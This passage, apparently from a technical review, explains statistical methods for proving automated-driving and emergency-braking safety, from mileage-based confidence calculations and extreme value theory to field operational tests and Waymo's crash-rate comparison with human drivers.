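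Zhao, Salako and colleagues take the human death rate used by RAND as the accepted rate and set a goal a hundred times lower. RAND calculated that 275 million miles without a death would give 95 per cent confidence that a car meets the accepted rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues find that engineers need 69 million such miles if they were 90 per cent sure beforehand that the car meets the goal, and 476 million if they were 10 per cent sure.

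By the same formula, engineers with a prior confidence of 50 per cent would need 273 million miles, almost the event-free distance, and those with 95 per cent would need no driving at all. Engineers who start at 90 per cent have odds of 9 to 1 and need 19 to 1, so the drive only has to roughly double the odds. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would complete 69 million miles without a death 47 per cent of the time. The method is conservative about the shape of the prior, but the 90 per cent is an assumption. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this figure could come from verifying simple backup systems and from the record of similar systems. A long record of that kind would be hard to find for a car supposedly a hundred times safer than a human driver.

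A strong prior belief also increases the required distance if deaths do occur. In the RAND example with 43 deaths, where the claim is that the car's death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, the distance rises from 5 billion to 79 billion miles. This happens because the worst prior puts the favourable probability on an almost perfect car, for which 43 deaths would be practically impossible.

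The method can also count miles driven with an earlier software version as partial evidence for a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no more miles. At 99 per cent certainty they need another 19 million, and at 80 per cent another 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles that the old version needed because the engineers' strong belief in the design goal applied only to the old version. Betschinske and colleagues are wary of this kind of transfer, since even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour considerably.

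Detail missing from the records can matter as much as the prior. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in an automated car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a coarse log may show only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference as long as the log contains no failures.

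After one failure, the amount of further driving needed depends heavily on whether the analysis considers the type of mistake. In the paper's example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring the earlier confidence requires roughly 10 billion further correct decisions if the analysis ignores the type of mistake, and about 10 trillion if it takes the type into account. If the engineers' prior evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor never makes that type of mistake, no amount of further driving is enough, because a sceptic can treat the single mistake as proof that the monitor is bad.

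A coarse log can make a system look better than a detailed one would. When types are missing, Salako and Muhammad calculate the result for every possible combination and keep the worst. Recording the type in the first place is usually better. Their figures are numbers of decisions, which they do not convert into miles or crashes.

### Splitting the hazard into parts

The rate of collisions caused by an emergency braking system missing obstacles is the rate at which obstacles appear multiplied by the chance that the system misses one. Engineers can measure these separately, using the method and data that suit each.

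Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work this out for a simplified car that drives at constant speed along a straight road with occasional stationary obstacles. The software estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle many times a second and brakes fully when the estimate falls below a threshold. The car hits the obstacle only if every estimate in the critical stretch is too high. Because successive camera images tend to share the same error, the researchers use only the error probability of the most reliable estimate instead of multiplying the probabilities for all the estimates together. The result can overstate the risk of a crash but not understate it.

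To show that a car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km, engineers might show separately that it meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 km and fails to detect fewer than one in 1,000 of them. If each statement has a confidence level of 95 per cent, the chance that at least one test wrongly passes is at most 5 + 5 = 10 per cent, so the combined confidence level is at least 90 per cent.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate the sample sizes for a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres. The engineers want to prove that obstacles occur at most once per 1,000 km and that the system misses at most one obstacle in 1,000. The calculation assumes that both true rates are half these limits. At 90 per cent combined confidence and 80 per cent power for each part, the test requires 15,922 approaches to obstacles and about 26,500 km of road observations. A direct test at the same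 confidence level would require 2.3 million km without a collision.

With one obstacle every 2,000 km, a car would have to drive about 32 million km to meet 15,922 of them in traffic. The method therefore reduces road driving only if engineers can stage the approaches on a track or in a laboratory, and only if the staged obstacles are as hard to detect as real ones. No formula corrects for the difference between a clean dummy in daylight and a tyre on a wet road at dusk, which is harder to see.

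The same idea is harder to apply to false activations. Here the trigger could be a false collision prediction, which becomes a false activation if the decision step brakes in response. If engineers want to show that at most one false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking, they need to prove only that false predictions occur less than once per 1,600 miles, which is quick. But showing that at most one in 1,000 leads to braking takes about 3,000 false predictions without braking. At one per 1,600 miles, collecting them takes 4.9 million miles, the same as the direct test. Betschinske and colleagues report that simulations of this split also needed additional samples. They suggest running the current software on recordings from older systems, if engineers can show that the false predictions in them are equivalent. There is no method yet for showing this equivalence.

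Engineers can also estimate the rate of false activations separately from the fraction that cause harm. If one false activation in ten caused a collision, the system could brake falsely ten times as often for the same harm, and the required test distance would fall from 4.9 million miles to 490,000. That fraction has to come from other data, and it depends on how hard and how long the system brakes.

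Testing can be reduced further if a car has two separate channels for detecting obstacles. If each misses one in 1,000, independently of the other, both miss one in a million. Engineers can test each channel with about 3,000 runs without a miss, while testing the pair directly would take 3 million. But a common cause, such as heavy rain, can make both channels miss the same obstacle. If one miss in a hundred affects both, the pair fails about ten times as often as calculated. Betschinske and colleagues add that a fully independent second channel for all of AEB is usually neither affordable nor desirable.

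### From near misses to collisions

Near misses are far more common than collisions, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of them is not a collision rate. Engineers can use extreme value theory to estimate a collision rate from near misses. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics to estimate hundred-year floods from shorter records. It describes how the largest values of a quantity become rarer as they increase, so engineers can fit a curve to the near misses and extend it to the point of collision.

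A suitable quantity is the brake threat number, the braking a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking it can achieve. Above 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision. Engineers choose a high threshold u and take the peak value x from each encounter that exceeds it. For a high enough threshold, theory predicts that the share of these peaks above any value x is approximately

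(1 + ξ × (x − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from fitting the formula to the data. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u) / σ). Another method, block maxima, divides the drive into equal stretches and fits a related curve to the largest value from each.

Suppose a car records 100 peaks above 0.5 in 100,000 km, and the fit gives σ = 0.06 and ξ = 0. The share of peaks that reach 1 is then e^(−0.5 / 0.06), or 0.024 per cent, which means one unavoidable collision per 4.2 million km, about 40 times the distance driven. But this estimate is of little use without an error range, because with 100 peaks the random error in ξ is about 0.1. If ξ were 0.1 and σ stayed the same, the estimate would be one collision per 430,000 km, and if ξ were −0.1, one per 60 billion km.

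The most sustained work on this method for cars comes from Daniel Åsljung and colleagues in Gothenburg. In 2016, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared two measures, closeness to a collision and closeness to the point where a collision becomes inevitable, and found the second more robust. A likely reason is that time to collision ignores how hard the collision is to avoid. A driver one second from hitting a stationary car can stop with gentle braking of 1.4 metres per second squared at 10 km/h, but would need 14 at 100 km/h, which is more than the tyres can deliver.

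Their 2017 paper *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* tested the method on a 250,000 km field test. The estimated frequency of rear-end collisions was reasonable compared with crash statistics. An event-free test against the US rear-end benchmark would take about 8 million km at 95 per cent confidence, roughly 30 times as far. This ratio is only a rough guide to the possible reduction in driving, because agreement with crash statistics is a weaker result than a test with a fixed error rate. Betschinske and colleagues also conclude that the approach needed much less driving than standard tests, but warn that the estimates depend heavily on the chosen measure and on choices made in the fitting. In *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (2017), Åsljung found that several automatic fitting methods worked well, but that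 those giving more weight to the most extreme data could lead to different conclusions.

The thesis used data from human drivers to have a known collision rate for comparison. It is less certain that the method works as well for automated systems, because extrapolation assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of the near misses in the data. That is plausible for a driver who follows too closely. But if a camera fails to recognise an overturned lorry, the car may hit it at full speed after years of driving with wide margins, with no earlier near misses to indicate the risk.

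More recent studies have extended the method without removing this difficulty. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied it to brake threat numbers from Volvo field data, choosing the threshold systematically and giving confidence intervals for the average time between failures. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) describes a model fitted to data from Waymo's sensors at six sites. The model underestimated the less severe near misses when checked against observations, and this check provides little evidence about the extrapolation to crashes.

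The method can also address false activations if engineers measure how close the software came to braking without cause. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (2024) proposes this for emergency systems. The measurement requires access to the software's internal values, which an outside tester usually lacks.

Extreme value theory may be most useful as an early warning after release. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) used a fictional development project to compare a monitor based on the theory with simply counting harmful events. The monitor considerably reduced the public's risk from an unsafe release. Errors are also less serious at this stage, because a false alarm leads to an investigation, whereas a mistaken estimate before release could put an unsafe car on the road.

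### The verdict on ten ways to reduce testing

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the road testing of AEB and similar systems. They rated each on whether engineers can calculate the saving, how easily the result could be wrong, what is still missing before anyone can use it, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. None of the ten can fully replace road testing, and none is both widely accepted and fully worked out. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. The supplier Continental funded the work and would gain from shorter tests, which gives the negative finding some weight.

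Another of the ten methods is to accept a lower confidence level. This needs no new mathematics, but the researchers found no publication that proposes it, and they warn that others could see an unjustified reduction as negligence. A further method is to drive mainly on routes where the system is likely to fail and then weight the results to represent normal traffic, as importance sampling does in simulation. The researchers found nobody who had calculated how many road miles this would save, because a route has too many features that might affect the system. Testers can, however, safely leave out conditions in which the system is switched off.

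The remaining two options are converting old recordings for new sensors and replacing distance with a set of test scenarios. The researchers found no accepted figure for how much of real traffic the scenarios must cover. Their examples of options without major gaps are splitting the path from hazardous behaviour to harm, sequential testing and independent channels, but they say even these lack practical guidance. For further research they favour extreme value theory and splitting the path to harm, because engineers can also use both to learn how failures develop. They expect some road testing to remain even if scenario methods mature, since engineers need driving data to check that the scenarios cover what happens on the road.

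## Field operational tests with ordinary drivers

Researchers use field operational tests with ordinary drivers to study how people drive when their car assists them. Regan and Richardson, in *Planning and Implementing Field Operational Tests of Intelligent Transport Systems*, describe a pioneering test from the late 1990s in which University of Michigan researchers lent 10 cars with an early form of adaptive cruise control (ACC) to 108 drivers. A Swedish test of speed warnings and limiters used more than 4,500 vehicles. The results of such tests were hard to compare because their methods differed so much, so the European Commission funded FESTA, a six-month project that produced a common handbook in 2008.

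### From question to analysis

The handbook, which FOT-Net, CARTRE and ARCADE now maintain, has researchers start with a question, such as whether ACC makes rear-end crashes less likely. They turn it into a testable hypothesis, for example that people brake hard less often with ACC than without it. They then choose a performance indicator, here the number of hard braking events per 100 km, which determines what the car has to record. The method works well for ACC, which people use for hours at a time, but less well for AEB, because most drivers will finish the study without a single activation.

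The drivers should resemble the system's future users in age, experience and attitude, since patient and impatient drivers may use it differently. Because the drivers are volunteers, recruitment can distort the sample. In the handbook's example, a payment of 500 euros may attract people on low incomes and insult people on very high ones. Drivers who drop out also distort the sample if they differ from those who stay.

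Researchers can compare a group of drivers who have the system with a group who don't, or have every driver drive both with and without it. To detect a small effect, the handbook gives a sample size of two groups of 400 drivers for the first design and a single group of 400 for the second. The second number is cautious because it is correct only if a driver's behaviour in one period has no correlation with the same driver's behaviour in the other. With a correlation of 0.5, about 200 drivers are enough.

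During the baseline period, the recorders can also log the warnings that the driver would have received. Ideally, the baseline and the treatment period, when the system is on, have the same length and cover the same seasons, but projects often shorten the baseline. If everyone drives first without the system and then with it, the effects of other changes, such as in the weather, police enforcement or familiarity with a new car, can look like effects of the system. A control group that never gets the system solves this problem, as does having half the drivers start with the system on. With the second solution, however, habits learned with the system may carry over into the baseline.

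Before the main test, researchers run a small pilot to check the recorders, the questionnaires and the analysis. In the analysis, they first remove faulty data and calculate the indicators. They then compare the two periods under similar conditions, such as daytime motorway driving in dense traffic. Finally, they estimate what would happen if every car had the system.

### Why drivers count for more than miles

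Trips by the same person resemble each other, and survey statisticians express the resulting loss of information as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of observations per driver and ρ is the within-driver correlation, the share of total variation that comes from lasting differences between drivers. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

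Suppose 100 drivers make 200 trips each, and ρ is 0.1 for the average following distance on a trip. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 20,000 trips provide about as much information as 957 independent ones. Doubling the length of the study raises that number to 978, while doubling the number of drivers raises it to 1,914. With 100 drivers, the number can never exceed 1,000, however many trips they make. An analyst who treats all 20,000 trips as independent will report an error range 4.6 times too narrow.

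Comparing each driver with themselves removes lasting differences in driving style, but drivers also differ in how they respond to a system, and the same formula applies to those differences. Crashes are an exception because they are so rare that few drivers have more than one during a study. This makes ρ tiny, so extra miles help almost as much as extra drivers, but the number of miles required is enormous.

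### euroFOT

The first large European test of this kind, euroFOT, ran from May 2008 to June 2012 and involved 28 companies and research organisations, led by Ford. euroFOT's *Deliverable D11.3 Final Report* reports about 1,200 drivers, almost 1,000 cars and trucks and more than 35 million km. The test had a three-month baseline and nine months of treatment. The systems tested included ACC with forward collision warning, lane departure warning, blind spot information and ordinary cruise control.

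The most detailed figures on following and braking come from a German fleet of 100 cars with ACC and collision warning. Benmimoun, Zlocki and Eckstein, in *Behavioral Changes and User Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, report that dealers recruited drivers who had already bought a car with both systems, so everyone in the sample had chosen to have them. The cars had no cameras because the researchers did not want to modify customers' cars or influence their driving. The fleet covered 1.95 million km, and the comparison used 233,000 km of baseline driving and 747,000 km of treatment driving from 84 drivers.

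When ACC was active on motorways, the average time gap to the car ahead was 16 per cent longer than in the baseline. Gaps under half a second were 73 per cent less frequent and hard braking 67 per cent less frequent. Benmimoun and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to ACC, because hard braking did not decrease when only the collision warning was on. Part of the improvement follows from ACC's design, which does not let the driver select a gap shorter than the legal minimum.

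These percentages cover only driving with ACC active, and drivers chose when to use it. The collision warning system registered 1.53 warnings per 100 km in the baseline. In the treatment period, the rate was 0.31 with ACC active and 1.80 with it off, probably because people used ACC in calm traffic and drove the difficult stretches themselves. ACC was active for about half the motorway distance, so the rate for the whole treatment period was roughly 1.1. This is 30 per cent below the baseline, compared with 80 per cent when only driving with ACC active is counted. The 30 per cent figure is the better estimate of the effect of owning the system, although it still compares three months of the year with the other nine.

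Other systems had smaller measured effects. Lane departure warning slightly improved lane keeping, but the decrease in sideways incidents was not statistically significant. About 80 per cent of drivers felt that blind spot information made them safer, but most tests on the recorded data showed no significant effect.

euroFOT became widely known for its estimate that adaptive cruise control (ACC) with collision warning in cars could affect between 2.2 and 5.7 per cent of injury accidents on motorways. This estimate is an extrapolation, since the German fleet had fewer than four accidents, which Benmimoun and colleagues considered too few for any statistical conclusion. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning systems can reduce harsh braking* lists the steps of the extrapolation for cars.

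| Road | Measured: driving with the system in use | Measured: improvement in safety indicators | Extrapolated: fewer rear-end crashes | Extrapolated: fewer accidents of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 51% | 32–82% | 16–42% | 2.2–5.8% |
| Rural | 31% | 32–45% | 10–14% | 0.47–0.65% |
| Urban | 19% | 32% | 6% | 0.14% |

The upper motorway estimate starts from the best indicator, which improved by 82 per cent. The system was in use for 51 per cent of driving, and multiplying the two gives 42 per cent fewer rear-end crashes. The figures imply that rear-end crashes are about 14 per cent of motorway accidents, so motorway accidents as a whole would fall by 5.8 per cent. euroFOT gives 5.7 per cent, and the difference is due to rounding.

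The calculation assumes that crashes fall by the same percentage as the indicator. It also assumes that the half of motorway driving done with ACC would otherwise contain half of the rear-end crashes, which is doubtful if drivers switch ACC off in dense traffic. If that half of the driving contained only a quarter of the crashes, the upper estimate would drop below 3 per cent. euroFOT's final report warns that the percentages depend on an extensive set of assumptions, but euroFOT (2012) gave the press only the upper figure.

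The euroFOT trial was too small to measure a reduction in rear-end crashes directly. At the US rate of one such crash per 1.6 million miles, its 35 million km of driving would include 13 or 14. Detecting a 20 per cent reduction with 80 per cent power would require about 635 crashes, or more than a billion miles of driving split equally between baseline and treatment.

### Two American tests

The American tests were smaller, and each driver took part for a much shorter time. The Automotive Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) test, led by General Motors, combined ACC with forward collision warning. The Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) test followed in 2009 and 2010 and used only warnings, which covered collisions ahead, lane changes, drifting out of the lane and excessive speed before curves.

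| | ACAS | IVBSS | euroFOT's German fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 11 | 16 | 100 |
| Drivers | 96 | 108 | 98 |
| Miles | 137,000 | 213,000 | 1.2 million |
| Baseline per driver | 1 week | 12 days | 3 months |
| Treatment per driver | 2 to 3 weeks | 28 days | 9 months |

NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test* (2005) reports that participants in short pilot trials had liked the collision warning, but the first drivers to use it for weeks complained of needless alerts. Stationary objects at the roadside triggered about half of the alerts. The team changed the software twice during the test, so the main results come from the 66 drivers who had the third version. Another 15 drivers had the first version and 15 had the second.

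Even with the last version, 36 per cent of the urgent alerts in manual driving came from stationary objects that were never in the car's path. Only one alert was for a vehicle that had stood in the lane throughout the approach. Ignoring objects that the radar had never detected moving would have removed more than a third of the alerts, including only one that might have mattered. Track tests with a stationary dummy car cannot reveal this trade-off, because the track lacks the thousands of signs and mailboxes that drivers pass on ordinary roads.

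With the collision warning available, drivers spent 26 per cent of their following time less than a second behind the car ahead, compared with 30 per cent in the baseline. Such short gaps were a third as common with ACC as in manual driving. But the collision warning did not change the number or severity of conflicts in which one car closed in on another, and drivers did not brake sooner.

Drivers in the test also differed widely. One had 0.08 urgent alerts per 100 miles and another had 4.34, and NHTSA concludes that such differences influenced the data more than any other factor. The planners did not expect any rear-end crashes and planned to study near crashes instead. At the US rate, there would be 0.09 rear-end crashes in 137,000 miles on average.

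Nodine, Lam and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation*, found clearer effects on steering than on car-following. Drivers strayed out of their lane 21 per cent less often with the warnings on. *Safety Impact of an Integrated Crash Warning System*, also by Nodine, Lam and colleagues, reports that drivers signalled 75 per cent of their lane changes with the warnings on, compared with 62 per cent without them. On roads other than freeways, however, the average gap to the car ahead shrank from 2.05 to 1.98 seconds, a small but statistically significant change for the worse.

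Only three crashes happened during the test, so Nodine and colleagues estimated the benefit from near crashes. Software selected 1,946 candidates by how hard the driver had braked or steered, and a review of the videos confirmed a real threat in 1,810. They defined each warning's effectiveness as the percentage by which the near-crash rate was lower with the system than without it. This was 40 per cent for lane-change near crashes and 13 per cent for road-departure near crashes. From figures like these, they projected that fitting the system to every car would prevent 162,000 to 788,000 US crashes a year, or 6 to 29 per cent of the crashes it addresses.

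The near-crash data are weaker than the projection suggests. For all types combined, only the youngest of three age groups showed a significant change, a 19 per cent reduction, and with several subgroups one such result can easily be chance. The analysis also included only drivers who had near crashes in both periods, which favours the system because the baseline was less than half as long as the treatment period. If drivers average one near crash of some type per 1,000 miles in both periods, those who happen to have at least one in the short baseline will show a high baseline rate, and the system will appear to prevent 36 per cent of near crashes when it prevents none. The bias is negligible for all near crashes combined, because the average driver had about five in the baseline, but it could be large for rare types if the researchers applied the rule to each type separately.

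A later US test with trucks is more informative about AEB itself. FleetOwner's *NHTSA study collision avoidance systems can reduce crashes* reports that 169 drivers covered more than 3 million miles in 150 tractor-trailers. NHTSA examined 6,000 activations, including every automatic braking event, and found none associated with a collision. If the activations were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 2,000 leads to a collision. The upper limit for automatic braking alone is higher, because many of the activations were only alerts.

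### From near crashes to crashes

All three tests with cars relied on surrogate measures, and some evidence connects these to crashes. For example, the crash rate that Åsljung and colleagues extrapolated from near misses agreed reasonably well with crash statistics. This supports a link between near misses and crashes in ordinary driving, but to evaluate a safety system, researchers need the link to stay the same when the system is on.

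Ference and Najm (2005), in *Overview and Evaluation of the Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test*, separate two effects that make this condition clear:

crash rate with the system / crash rate without it = exposure ratio × prevention ratio

The exposure ratio compares how often drivers get into a conflict with and without the system. The prevention ratio compares the chance that a conflict ends in a crash with and without it. Suppose ACC reduces conflicts by two-thirds, but drivers pay less attention and are twice as likely to crash in each remaining conflict. Crashes then fall by only one-third. If drivers are three times as likely to crash, the benefit disappears, even though the near-crash count is just as low.

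Test cars can measure the exposure ratio, but they have too few crashes to measure the prevention ratio, which has to come from a model. Ference and Najm used simulations based on how drivers reacted in the test. The near-crash calculation for IVBSS leaves out the prevention ratio, in effect assuming that it equals one.

A surrogate is least reliable when the system changes it directly. ACC can brake only moderately, so hard braking becomes rarer whether or not the traffic is safer. AEB can make driving look more dangerous than it is, because a successful emergency stop counts as a hard braking event. Surrogates can also disagree with each other. In euroFOT, ordinary cruise control reduced hard braking and critically short gaps but strongly increased speeding. euroFOT concluded that the system had no effect on safety, but whether the net effect is good or bad depends on how much weight each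 measure gets, and those weights can be determined only from crash data.

ACC is the clearest example of this problem. Its surrogate results in euroFOT were excellent, but the European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report ADAS 2021* (2022) describes the evidence on its safety benefits as conflicting, while rating AEB as beneficial. FIA Region I (2026), a federation of motoring clubs, infers that ACC improves road safety from drivers' high trust in it and frequent use of it. Frequent use is necessary for a benefit, but it also gives drivers more time to stop paying attention.

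euroFOT offers some evidence of that. Drivers using ACC with collision warning were three times as likely to be looking at something unrelated to driving, such as a map or a passenger. The difference vanished during incidents, from which euroFOT concluded that drivers returned their attention to the road when the traffic required it. This is reassuring about dangers that develop visibly. It is weaker evidence about a car ahead that brakes without warning while the driver is looking at the map, since a handful of crashes cannot show how often that goes wrong.

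Neither American test found a notable increase in such distractions, but their drivers had the systems for no more than four weeks, which may be too short for habits to form. In the German fleet, drivers spent 31 per cent more time driving with ACC in the last month of the study than in the first. In ACAS, the collision warning at first made middle-aged drivers less likely to follow closely for long periods, but this effect faded within the three weeks.

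The first days of a test can be misleading because drivers play with a new system. In ACAS, urgent alerts jumped briefly when the warning became available, and some drivers set them off on purpose to show passengers. Ference and Najm therefore compared the baseline with only the second half of the distance driven with the system on. A longer test would have reduced the novelty effect and the uncertainty about drivers' habits, though it would have added little to the effective sample size.

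### Pilots of automated driving

Field operational tests compare driving with a system switched on to a baseline period with it off. Barnard, Innamaa and colleagues (2016), in *Methodology for field operational tests of automated vehicles*, point out that this is impossible in a fully automated car, because the whole vehicle is the system. Researchers could compare the automated car with today's cars, but many of these already have some automation, and driving habits vary from place to place. Alternatively, they could take the baseline from separate studies that record people's everyday driving. Some indicators also lose their meaning. For example, time spent looking away from the road is a warning sign only if the driver has to supervise the car.

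The newer projects still follow the same sequence from research question to analysis, but their focus has shifted from driver behavior to vehicle behavior and changes in people's travel, according to *Methodology for Field Operational Tests* (Barnard and Koskinen, 2023). Most of these tests are also much smaller because the systems are new and complex, so the handbook's maintainers wrote a shortened version for small pilots.

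The smaller scale of pilots makes it harder to study long-term use. FOT-Net, CARTRE and ARCADE note that participants in earlier tests often had months to get used to a system and form an opinion of it, whereas participants in a pilot may take only a short ride, possibly with a safety driver. Researchers can learn from such a ride how the car keeps its distance or handles a merge, but not whether its owner will still be ready to take over after six months without an incident.

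## Crash records from vehicles already in use

Once a safety system is on sale, its owners soon drive farther with it than any test fleet could, and the police and insurers record many of their crashes. euroFOT would have needed more than a billion miles to detect a 20 per cent reduction in rear-end crashes, a distance that all American drivers together cover in under three hours. But the results arrive only after the public has started using the system and been exposed to any faults it has.

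### Emergency braking

The newest large study of AEB is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, run by the non-profit MITRE. Nine carmakers supplied equipment lists for 98 million cars and light trucks from model years 2015 to 2023. Using vehicle identification numbers, analysts at MITRE found 7.7 million of these vehicles in police crash reports from 16 states, including about 583,000 that had run into the vehicle ahead.

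The analysts did not know how far each car had driven, so they could not calculate crashes per mile. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which measures how much a group of cars is on the road by how often other drivers hit those cars from behind. AEB should affect how often a car strikes the one in front, but not how often another car strikes it. The reduction is then

reduction = 1 − (striking / struck, with AEB) / (striking / struck, without AEB)

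If cars without AEB struck another car 100 times for every 100 times they were struck, and cars with AEB did so only 50 times, the reduction would be 50 per cent. The analysts also adjusted for driver age, weather, speed limit, vehicle type and other differences.

| Crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, all | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Rear-end, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
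| Rear-end, serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists, serious injury or death | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

The data include so many rear-end crashes that the random error is tiny, and most of the uncertainty comes from the method. AEB may change how often a car is struck from behind, because hard or needless braking gives the driver behind less time to react. If AEB made such crashes 5 per cent more frequent, the true reduction would be about 47 per cent instead of 49, which is well outside the stated interval. PARTS cites studies with actual mileages that support its choice of comparison crash. An older IIHS study, summarised by FI Magazine, avoided the problem by counting crashes per registered vehicle per year, and found 43 per cent fewer rear-end crashes for pickups with AEB. This fits the PARTS results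 fairly well, since they also show AEB to be less effective in full-size pickups.

Insurance records show smaller reductions. PARTS cites claims studies in which some driver assistance systems reduced injury liability claims by up to 24 per cent. The effect on claims should be smaller because they also arise from crashes that AEB cannot prevent.

The reduction is smaller for serious and fatal rear-end crashes than for milder ones, perhaps because the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. Even this data set was too small to give a stable result for deaths alone. PARTS plans a separate study using the national database of fatal crashes.

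The benefit for pedestrians and cyclists could range from slight to modest, but the interval rules out an effect close to the one on rear-end crashes. The difference may be partly because the cars in the study predate the pedestrian tests in the new US standard, and partly because AEB works less well in low light.

These figures are averages over many designs, and PARTS does not identify individual carmakers, so a regulator cannot use them to find a poor system. Every car with AEB in the study also had forward collision warning, so the results show the combined effect of the two. The analysts knew which systems the factory had fitted but not whether the driver had switched them off.

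Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has improved, reducing rear-end crashes by 45.5 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. Comparing cars with and without AEB becomes harder with each model year because fewer new cars lack it. New cars also crash less for other reasons, so the analysts had to subtract an estimate of that effect.

Researchers can also use crash records to check the surrogate measures from field operational tests. In IVBSS, drivers with a package of warnings strayed out of their lane 21 per cent less often and had 13 per cent fewer road-departure near crashes. In the PARTS data, cars with only a lane departure warning had 2 per cent fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes. The interval for this reduction runs from −0.5 to 4.7 per cent, so the warning may have no effect. Drivers use lane-keeping systems less than other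 kinds of assistance, which could account for some of the difference between the two results.

### Waymo's crash comparison

Far fewer cars have an automated driving system, but Waymo's fleet has now driven enough to compare crash rates. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the counts implied by Waymo's published figures. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, with the human rate taken as exact.

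| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

This mileage is more than enough to compare rates of injuries and airbag deployments with those of human drivers. Three serious crashes is a small number, but human drivers would have had so many more over the same distance that chance cannot explain the difference. The count could still rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown when it can't obtain the report. Each additional crash would lower the reduction by less than 2 percentage points.

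Results for single cities can be statistically much weaker. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

The mileage is still too small to compare death rates. At the national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths in 271 million miles. RAND's calculation requires roughly that distance without a death for 95 per cent confidence, so even one death would leave the record short. Waymo agrees that its mileage is too small, and it includes deaths in the serious injury category without reporting them separately. As indirect evidence, it cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when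 it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

The benefit also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and these make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. The published totals don't show how often the Waymo struck the other vehicle and how often it was struck.

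An independent study found a smaller but still large benefit. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined the crash reports that operators of automated cars filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. It included only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police, which were 22 per cent of the 736 crashes. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. The Poisson confidence interval for this reduction is about 59 to 75 per cent.

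IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Results for all reportable crashes varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

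### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police reports and state mileage estimates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. The researchers also give more weight to the parts of a county where Waymo drives most. The resulting human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

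NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious-injury and airbag crashes, because no estimate exists for airbag crashes. If some human crashes of these kinds also go unreported, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

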